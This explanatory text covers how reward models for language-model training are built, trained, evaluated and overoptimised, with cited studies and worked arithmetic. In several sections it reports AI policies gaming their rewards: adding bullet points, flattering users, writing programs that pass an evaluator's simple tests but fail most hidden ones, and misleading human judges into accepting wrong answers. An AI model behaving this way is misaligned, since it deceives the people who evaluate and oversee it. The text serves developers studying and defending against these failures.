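To make a reward model, the developer copies the network and swaps the output layer for a reward head that returns one number:

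r(x, A) = w · h + b.

Here h is the final hidden state, w is a list of 4,096 new weights and b is a constant. The program multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The new weights usually start at random, so the first scores are meaningless, even though h already holds a lot of information about the response.

The network produces one hidden state per token, and the program computes the score from the last one. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last one covers the whole response. If a length limit cuts off the end of a long response, a mistake in the missing part can't affect the score.

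Developers then train the reward model on the pairs with the usual pairwise loss. They can adjust all the weights, only the reward head (as in the ABC-Align experiments), or a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than adjusting all the weights). The fine-tuned model doesn't change, because the reward model is built from a separate copy. Developers normally freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning starts.

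The loss depends only on the margin, so the constant b cancels out, as does any amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could score two answers about a rash 5.1 and 4.1, and a similarly good pair of answers about a tax form −2.0 and −3.0, and its loss would be the same as if all four scores were on one scale. Rewards are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that its labellers' own answers averaged zero.

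### Training settings

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Reward models need a low one, because large updates can overwrite what the network learned in pretraining. For its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, Meta used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest reward model and 10⁻⁵ for the others, with 512 pairs per batch. Alibaba used 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64 for its first Qwen chatbots. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the labels but means fewer updates. One pass through 64,000 pairs gives 1,000 updates with 64 pairs per batch and 125 with 512.

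Both companies trained for one pass through the data, and Meta had found that longer training could lead to overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the practice of training for one pass as part of a project that trained 120 reward models. The table shows scores on its benchmark, where guessing would score about 25. All the reward models in the table started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, and were trained on 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o.

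| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second pass over the training data improved the reward model at the two lower learning rates, but every extra pass at the highest rate made it worse. Elsewhere in the paper, two reward models trained with identical settings differed by about a point, so the smaller differences here could be due to chance. One pass is still a sensible default, but two are also worth trying at a low learning rate.

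The usual sign of overfitting is a loss that keeps falling on the training pairs while rising on held-out ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models for three passes to study this. Held-out accuracy peaked after the first pass, at 65% on one dataset and 72% on another, and had fallen to 63% and 69% by the end. The training loss also dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, as it would if the models had memorised the pairs.

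### Where the weights come from

"Same backbone" can mean that the reward model and the policy start from the same weights, or only that they have the same architecture (arrangement of layers). In practice, developers choose among four starting points.

| Starting point | What it shares with the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model itself | All the weights, at first | HuatuoGPT |
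| Its pretrained base | Architecture and pretraining, but not fine-tuning | Alibaba's first Qwen chatbots |
| A smaller model of the same family | Usually similar training data, but different weights | InstructGPT |
| A model from another family | Perhaps only some public training text | A public Gemma reward model used with a Llama policy |

Fine-tuning the backbone first improves the reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with one trained from Tulu's fine-tuned version of it. The reward model built on the pretrained version scored 72.9 on RewardBench, and the one built on the fine-tuned version scored 84.2. Most of the gain came from safety, which rose from 64.7 to 84.9, and difficult chat, which rose from 53.7 to 70.8.

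Malik and colleagues made the same comparison on their harder benchmark and found a smaller gain, from 64.9 to 68.2. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Ahrabian's team trained on the several thousand pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, while Malik's team used about 350,000. That is probably enough to teach a pretrained model some of what it would have learned from fine-tuning.

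The results also conflict on whether to start from a model trained further after fine-tuning. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, starting from a version of Tulu that had also gone through DPO or reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3% to 5%. Malik's team found no such loss. Their average score was 68.2 with the fine-tuned version and 68.7 with both later ones, although safety scores fell by more than three points. The choice between these versions seems to matter less than avoiding the pretrained base.

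The model family can matter as much as the training stage. In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench used a Llama 3 backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each. The best model of similar size beat the Llama one by 3% to 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were consistently ahead. These models are now old, but the results are still a reason to test more than one backbone, whichever family is currently best.

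Testing 40 backbones takes a lot of compute, so the team looked for a quicker way to choose one. Many ordinary language model benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward model quality, but each was poor at identifying the top few backbones. A formula that combined two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better, raising the overlap with the true top five to ten by 18% on average. However, the team seems to have fitted the formula to the same 40 models, so it may do less well on new ones.

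### The argument for sharing weights

In 2023, Meta said it initialized its reward models from its chatbots' weights to avoid a mismatch in knowledge between the two, which could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations.

1. The policy's answers draw on facts stored in its weights, including obscure ones.
2. A reward model without those facts can't distinguish a correct claim from a false one.
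3. Its score then depends on other qualities, such as fluency and confidence, which false claims can have too.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, so the policy learns to produce claims that merely sound right.
5. A reward model that starts from the policy's weights has the same facts available and can avoid this.

Some evidence suggests that a backbone's knowledge carries over to the reward model. In Malik's experiments, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, from a family known for mathematics, scored 71.6 on maths. One built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.9, even though it was much better at judging facts and safety.

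The last step is the weakest, because having a fact in the weights doesn't guarantee that it affects the reward. The labels determine which information the reward head uses. If labellers repeatedly choose confident falsehoods, the reward model learns to favour them, whatever the backbone contains. Copying the policy's weights also gives little protection when the policy lacks a fact and guesses, since the copy lacks it too. Strictly, the argument supports using a reward model with at least as much knowledge as the policy, and a larger model from another family could meet that condition better than an exact copy.

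Another argument for using this backbone is that the fine-tuned model assigns high probability to its own style of writing, so its hidden states may capture small differences between two of its own samples that another network would miss. This is plausible and consistent with the gains from fine-tuning. But those gains were measured on benchmarks with responses from many models, so they don't show that a reward model is especially good at comparing responses from its own starting model.

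### Shared errors, and a much smaller scorer

The obvious objection to using the fine-tuned model's backbone is that the reward model inherits its mistakes. If the fine-tuned model has the wrong year for a battle, the reward model may score the wrong year above the right one. A label can correct that error, but the reward model will still rely on its stored facts for the thousands of claims that no label covers. A model from another family also has errors, but some of them will be about different facts.

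For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the policy with 175 billion, which suggests that a reward model doesn't have to match the policy's knowledge. The smaller model saved a lot of computing power, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. That instability was also a problem for the value network, which helps the training algorithm by predicting what reward a response will get, because OpenAI initialized it with the reward model's weights.

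Labellers still preferred the large policy's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model behind it, 85% of the time. The policy also made up fewer facts than GPT-3 in tasks where the prompt supplied the information, though a reward model needs little outside knowledge to judge those. These results show that a reward model with less than 4% of the policy's parameters can greatly improve how well the policy follows instructions, but they are little evidence that it can improve accuracy on obscure facts. Labellers without time to check such facts wouldn't have noticed whether the policy got them right.

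### When the reward model comes from another lineage

The best evidence on shared starting weights comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The last column of the table gives the policy's average score on nine benchmark tasks after training. Before training, the average was 54.1. The "best of 16" column comes from a separate test with no policy training, in which the reward model picked one of 16 answers from the same fine-tuned model. That test used a somewhat different set of tasks.

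| Reward model's starting weights and training pairs | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu; pairs include the Tulu set | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu; Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; pairs include the Tulu set | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu; deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

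The reward models from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but produced some of the worst policies, and one of those policies barely improved on the starting point. A reward model trained on flipped labels did as well as the best Llama Instruct one, at 56.4. All nine reward models in the top row gave nearly the same result, including one that was trained for three passes at the highest learning rate and scored only 49.8 on the benchmark.

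Some of these runs differ only in the reward model's starting weights. With one pass over the Tulu pairs at the same learning rate, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 with two reward models that started from Tulu's weights, and 56.4 with one that started from Llama Instruct. With the Skywork pairs added, it scored 60.4 with a reward model started from Tulu, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two started from Llama Instruct. The gap persisted when the team reran the Llama reward models with a weaker drift penalty.

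Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu have the same architecture and descend from the same pretrained network, so they differ only in their later training. These similarities were evidently not enough for a reward model to succeed. But a reward model didn't have to start from an exact copy of the fine-tuned model, since two of the nine successful ones started from Tulu's later, reinforcement-trained version.

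The "best of 16" results make the failure harder to explain. Llama's reward models were better than Tulu's at choosing among the fine-tuned model's own answers, so its style wasn't a problem initially. The problem appeared only when the policy kept changing in response to their scores. Thousands of PPO updates can move a policy far from where it started, which picking from 16 samples can't do.

One possible explanation comes from a separate test, in which Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given base ranked answers from that base or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the team compared reward models trained on the same data. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's style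 and worsen its performance on the tasks. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

The paper recommends applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own fine-tuned model instead of downloading the reward model. The results support this for a policy like Tulu, but the experiments covered only one policy and three outside reward models. The team left out reward models whose tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) differs from the policy's, because they are complicated to combine with the policy. As a result, the team did not test a Qwen or Gemma reward model, which would be a more obvious case of a different family.

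### "Freedom" and "love"

A reward model also inherits values from the weights it starts with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The study grew out of an odd result from the year before, when researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

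To test whether this result held more generally, the team wrote 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used the reward models to score words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how familiar the words are.

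On average, both the Gemma and Llama reward models had more communion words, such as "love", than agency words, such as "freedom", among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Gemma's top ten included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The team then looked for the source in the language models themselves. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, they compared the two with

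score = ½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p).

The logarithms measure how much more likely the word is under Llama than under Gemma. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to write. If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 10%, the score is 0.35 × (−1.79), or −0.63. A stray symbol that is a thousand times more likely under Llama, but still has only a one-in-a-million chance there, scores almost zero.

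By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first among some 85,000 tokens when the team compared two small chat models, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The agency and communion pattern also appeared in the pretrained versions of the two small models, before any fine-tuning, so the preference data couldn't have created it there.

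### How many labels it takes

To test whether a reward model loses this lean during training, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and data. They used LoRA, two passes over the data, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 16 pairs per batch. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed.

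The team repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the pairs made little difference, but more pairs helped, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to reduce the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and Llama's persisted at the largest amount of data.

Some public reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings, so that figure doesn't show what ordinary training would do. LoRA might also have preserved the backbone's leanings in the team's own runs, and updating every weight could close the gap with fewer pairs.

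One-word answers are also a narrow test. A lean towards "Freedom" might hardly matter when the reward model compares two explanations of a tax form. It seems more likely to matter for advice about leaving a job or caring for a parent, where both answers can be accurate and the better one depends on what the reader values. Ordinary preference data may contain few such pairs, which would help explain why so much of it is needed. Christian and colleagues tested only a few dimensions of value, so the 100,000 figure is a rough estimate for one lean in two small models.

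### What reward models memorise

Training can also add habits that have little to do with quality. Verhoeven and colleagues measured these in two sets of human labels, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with 137,000. They trained 25 reward models on each set and left a different group of labellers out each time, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 models and absent for five. For each pair, they calculated

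memorisation = average probability of the right label when the pair was in training − the same average when it wasn't.

Suppose a reward model labels a pair correctly 95% of the time when that pair is in its training data. If it is still correct 93% of the time when trained without the pair, memorisation is 0.02, and the model has learned something general. If it is correct only 40% of the time without the pair, memorisation is 0.55, and the model has mostly memorised that pair's label.

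The team found that the reward model tended to memorise pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. Training greatly raised its confidence on these pairs but did little for similar pairs outside the training data. Ideally, a reward model would use general rules for such easy pairs and memorise only difficult exceptions. The PRISM loss took the strength of the preference into account, which could have produced the effect there, but strength was also a leading predictor of memorisation in Community, where the loss ignored it.

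The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the data was collected. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to score a response more highly if its style matched that of a model people usually liked. They had to memorise the cases where a popular model lost. This shortcut wasn't available in Community, where all the responses came from one model. On Community, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from less-educated labellers, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these labellers' English or topics, and concluded that the reward models were memorising something about the group.

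The reward models' other shortcuts were to favour longer answers and answers that did what the user asked. They handled new pairs well when the pairs fitted these rules, but more often had to memorise pairs won by a brief answer or, in PRISM, by a justified refusal. This is bad for safety because a policy in training will keep answering harmful requests in ways that no training pair covered, and the reward model will then favour compliance.

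These associations don't prove how the networks work internally, and the features the team measured explained only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation. The estimates are noisy because each pair was absent from only five models. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, though a smaller run with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

All the labels came from people, so the effect of adding AI labels is still unknown, but the recruitment result suggests a risk. Suppose people labelled responses from last year's version of a chatbot and an AI judge labelled responses from the current one. The reward model could learn to recognise each version's style and apply the human standard to the old version and the judge's to the new one. The policy writes in the new style, so its rewards would mostly reflect the judge's standard. Having people label even a modest number of current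 responses would make style a less reliable cue to which standard applies.

### One family for the judge, the policy and the reward model

A developer may use one model family throughout, with a large model labelling the pairs, a smaller one becoming the policy, and a copy of the smaller one becoming the reward model. The judge's known bias towards its own family matters little when both responses in a pair come from the same model, and the same should be true of the reward model's bias towards responses from its base model. Errors and values that the judge and reward model share don't cancel out, because two responses from the same model can still differ in their facts and priorities.

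The fine-tuned model's values can then enter the policy twice, through its starting probabilities and through the reward model. The exact solution for the drift penalty multiplies a response's starting probability by e^(r/λ), though real training falls short of this. Suppose the fine-tuned model is twice as likely to give advice that stresses independence as advice that stresses family ties, and people like both equally. If the reward model has inherited this lean and scores the independence advice 0.1 higher, and λ is 0.05, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 15 to 1. Without the inherited lean, they would stay at 2 to 1. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, which has the same lean.

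An AI judge from the same model family could add a third source of bias through its labels. Methods for correcting biased AI labels would help with that source, but they can't remove bias that is already in the reward model's weights. Even perfect labels leave that bias in place wherever the response pairs contain little information about the values in question.

ArmoRM, which has a Llama 3 backbone, chose most of the winners in the first Skywork collection. Christian and colleagues used the second version, and Gemma's reward model still leaned towards communion. If the labels carried a Llama lean, it wasn't enough to overcome Gemma's weights. This is weak evidence about how labels and backbone interact, because nobody has checked how many Skywork pairs involve such values.

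No experiment has yet varied the families of the judge, the policy and the reward model separately. Until an experiment does, the judge is probably the best of the three to change. Malik's results suggest that moving the reward model to another lineage can ruin the policy's training, while using a judge from another family requires no change to the training code. The new judge would still share some of the first judge's errors, so it doesn't replace human labels. A developer with 20,000 human labels has far fewer than the 100,000 pairs that weakened the gap between Llama and Gemma. The developer would do better to use some of those labels on questions where values differ than to spread them all evenly.

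A reward model from another family can still serve as a check. The developer trains it on the same labels, leaves it out of reinforcement learning, and looks for response pairs that the two reward models rank differently. Many of those disagreements should come from the backbones, since the labels are the same. People can then label the pairs.

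## Testing the reward model and training a policy against it

Developers usually start by testing a reward model's held-out accuracy. They keep some labelled pairs out of training and count how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. This test is quick, but it can't show how a policy will behave after thousands of updates against those scores, so developers also use other tests.

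| Test | What the developer does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Counts how often the label's winner scores higher | How confident the scores are, and any error the labeller also made |
| Calibration | Checks that responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time | Whether the model can rank responses at all, since always predicting 50% can be calibrated too |
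| Accuracy per criterion | Measures accuracy separately on facts, coherence and so on | How the model trades one criterion against another |
| Best of N | Has the reward model pick one of N sampled responses, then grades the pick | Responses that only a changed policy would write |
| Trained policy | Runs reinforcement learning and grades the resulting policy | Whether a poor result comes from the reward model or the training settings |

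Calibration affects how far training moves the policy. Suppose a reward model gives the response it scores higher a 90% chance of winning on each of 200 test pairs, but people choose that response on only 150 of them. A 90% chance corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, while the labels support a gap of 1.1. Halving all the scores fixes this without changing any ranking, so accuracy stays the same. In the exact solution for the drift penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling λ, so an overconfident reward model weakens the penalty even when λ is unchanged.

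### Why the test labels should come from people

If an AI judge supplied most of the training labels, a test set labelled by the same judge counts the reward model's answers as correct when they repeat the judge's mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, 200 of which compare a plain answer with a flattering one. The judge agrees with people on 90% of the ordinary pairs but only 30% of the flattery pairs. One reward model copies the judge perfectly, and another matches people 85% of the time on every kind of pair, with errors unrelated to the judge's. On the judge's labels, the first model scores 100% and the second about 70%, but on human labels the first scores 78% and the second 85%.

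| Test | Copies the judge | Errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, judge's labels | 100% | 70% |
| All pairs, human labels | 78% | 85% |
| Flattery pairs only, human labels | 30% | 85% |

Scoring the two models against the judge's labels ranks them in the wrong order. Scoring them against human labels corrects the order, but the worse model's 78% still looks respectable, and only its separate score of 30% on flattery pairs reveals the problem. With 200 such pairs, the margin of error on the 30% is about six points, so even a modest human-labeled test set would reveal a bias this large.

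The human test labels have to be independent of training. Their prompts shouldn't appear in the training data, the judge shouldn't have seen them as examples, and the human labellers shouldn't have seen the judge's verdicts.

An early project on factual accuracy shows how easily training and testing can overlap. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to split each response into separate claims and a smaller model to check those claims against Wikipedia. It labeled the response with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on these labels with DPO had a 58% lower error rate than Meta's chat version on biographies and a 40% lower one on medical questions.

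The team sensibly counted correct and incorrect facts separately, since a model can reduce its errors just by saying less. But the same checking procedure produced the labels and graded the results, so any kind of error it misses would go undetected in both. Checking 100 biographies by hand would have taken professional fact-checkers about 15 hours, at about nine minutes each.

### How RewardBench 2 tests factual accuracy

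RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them come from previously unreleased real conversations. In most areas, the reward model scores four answers and gets the point if the one good answer scores highest. The exception is a set of 102 prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On this set, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing calibration, every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

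For the 475 factuality prompts, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from several models, along with answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the team built sets of one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The team dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked some of the rest.

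This filter removes many bad labels, but not errors that GPT-4o and Claude share. It probably also makes the test easier by dropping many of the difficult sets. For maths, the team checked every example by hand because it considered even the best models unreliable graders.

The choice of labeller may also favour some reward models. On all five backbones of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a reward model trained on the Tulu pairs, which GPT-4o labelled, scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factuality than one trained on the Skywork pairs. In a part of the benchmark that needed no AI labels, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. There, the model trained on the Skywork pairs scored higher on all five backbones.

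Malik and colleagues conclude that the Tulu data is better for factuality. They may be right, since the set is also more than three times as large. But a reward model that had learned to repeat GPT-4o's mistakes would get the same advantage. However, the factuality part of the benchmark best predicted results on other tasks, most of which have known answers, so it must measure something real. Having people check a few hundred of the answers would show how much of the gap comes from the training data and the benchmark sharing a labeller.

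### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Reward models' benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers by the same fine-tuned model, on tasks including maths, coding and trivia. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which helps produce a high correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good reward models.

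Benchmark scores are much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. In the shared-lineage experiments, the nine most successful reward models had very different scores but produced policies that performed nearly equally well. Four other benchmark scores showed the same pattern, so switching to a similar benchmark wouldn't help. A policy trained by DPO on the Tulu preference data, without a reward model, did about as well as the best of these policies. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good.

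Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper failure with generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. They compared RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general chat model. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, with scores of 88.5 and 87.9 on RewardBench 2. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

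Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often picked the better response for unsound reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the reward model prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. A policy can then earn a higher reward by adding bullet points without being kinder. The team had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

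This explanation is plausible, but the head-to-head test involves only two reward models and one policy. The measure also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and graded the match. Gemini gave its own verdicts by far the lowest rate of unsound reasons, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, so the measure probably partly reflects similarity to Gemini. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and reports a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-N and trained policies than other benchmarks.

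### The overoptimisation curve

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The team needed far more quality judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the large model's score.

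True quality first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The team found that true quality follows

best of N: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d).

α describes the early gains and β how quickly errors in the reward model reduce them. For best of N, quality peaks at d = α / 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. With these values, picking from 16 answers gives a gain of 0.99, from 1,000 gives 1.25, and from 60,000 gives only 1.16. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

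Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much data helped substantially. A larger policy didn't overoptimise any sooner.

Random errors alone wouldn't make quality fall. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, then

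expected gain in quality = gain in score × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. With equal variances, half of every gain in score is real, so quality keeps rising at half the rate. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the errors must have had some other shape or have been systematic. A mixed-label reward model with a consistent bias is therefore more worrying than one with careless labels, as it was when the labels were pooled.

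*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes earlier work in which quality could rise and then fall during optimisation, but could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The pattern depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

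σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p reflects how far labels on one prompt carry over to others. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n responses is only about σ · √(2 ln n) above average, so extra labels raise this ceiling very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 11% if p is near 1. The largest useful K also grows slowly, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in labels.

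The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and small Qwen3 models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest model, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gain clearly did not grow in proportion to the number of labels. The trend also held when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The experiments used no human labels, no consistently biased judge and no full policy training, so the budget rule is a starting point for a developer with mixed labels.

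### How a slight preference grows

A bias too small to notice in the labels can dominate the finished policy. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a long answer half the time and an equally good short one the other half, and the labellers slightly prefer the long one. The table shows how often the policy would write the long answer if training with the drift penalty reached its exact optimum.

| Long answer wins the label | Extra reward for length | Long answers after training, λ = 0.1 | Long answers after training, λ = 0.05 |
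|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 69% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% | 88% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 labels, a developer couldn't reliably tell a 52.5% preference for long answers from an even split, yet that preference is enough to make nearly nine in ten answers long. The same arithmetic applies to a confident tone. The effect is smaller in real training runs because they stop short of the exact solution. But real answers aren't limited to two lengths, and a policy can write answers longer than any the labellers saw.

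Wen and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a model trained against votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers. Flattery is another example. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), people labelling Anthropic's dialogue data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, but the withdrawal doesn't show which labels or training signals were responsible.

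### When people are the ones misled

Testing a reward model on human labels protects against rewarding it for copying an AI judge, but a policy can also learn to exploit human judges. Wen and colleagues ran experiments in 2024 in which training barely improved a small chatbot's answers. They also measured how often people approved of wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

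| Task and reward during training | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, reward model from human verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, instead of using a learned reward model. They chose this rule because they had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests. It matched human verdicts nearly as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though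 it had failed the evaluator's first test.

On programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the result isn't due to a few easily misled people. When the team trained on actual correctness instead, the answers did improve and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

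*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other kinds of misleading text. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping test, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have considered the training a success. So for anything with a right answer, the final test needs reference answers, or experts with enough time to check the responses.

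### Defences and how well they work

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the widely used drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Raising it made true quality level off sooner. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty allowed a higher reward model score but did not measurably improve true quality. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer gains as much from saving regular checkpoints, having people judge each one, and keeping the best as from using the penalty.

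As another defence, the developer can train several reward models and trust a response only when they agree. If three models score a response 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, the developer can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation but, according to one study's title, didn't eliminate it. Ensembles have the same limitation as a panel of AI judges. Reward models trained on the same mixed labels will share the judge's preference for flattery, so even the lowest score for a flattering response will be inflated. Using different backbones helps only with errors that come from the backbone.

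Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people can label the responses that the reward model has started to overrate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. The survey attributes this finding to Gao and colleagues, but their main experiments trained each reward model on a fixed set of synthetic labels, so the size of the effect with real labellers is uncertain. For a mixed-label project, it makes sense to have people label the current policy's highest-scoring responses first, since any exploit will be among them.

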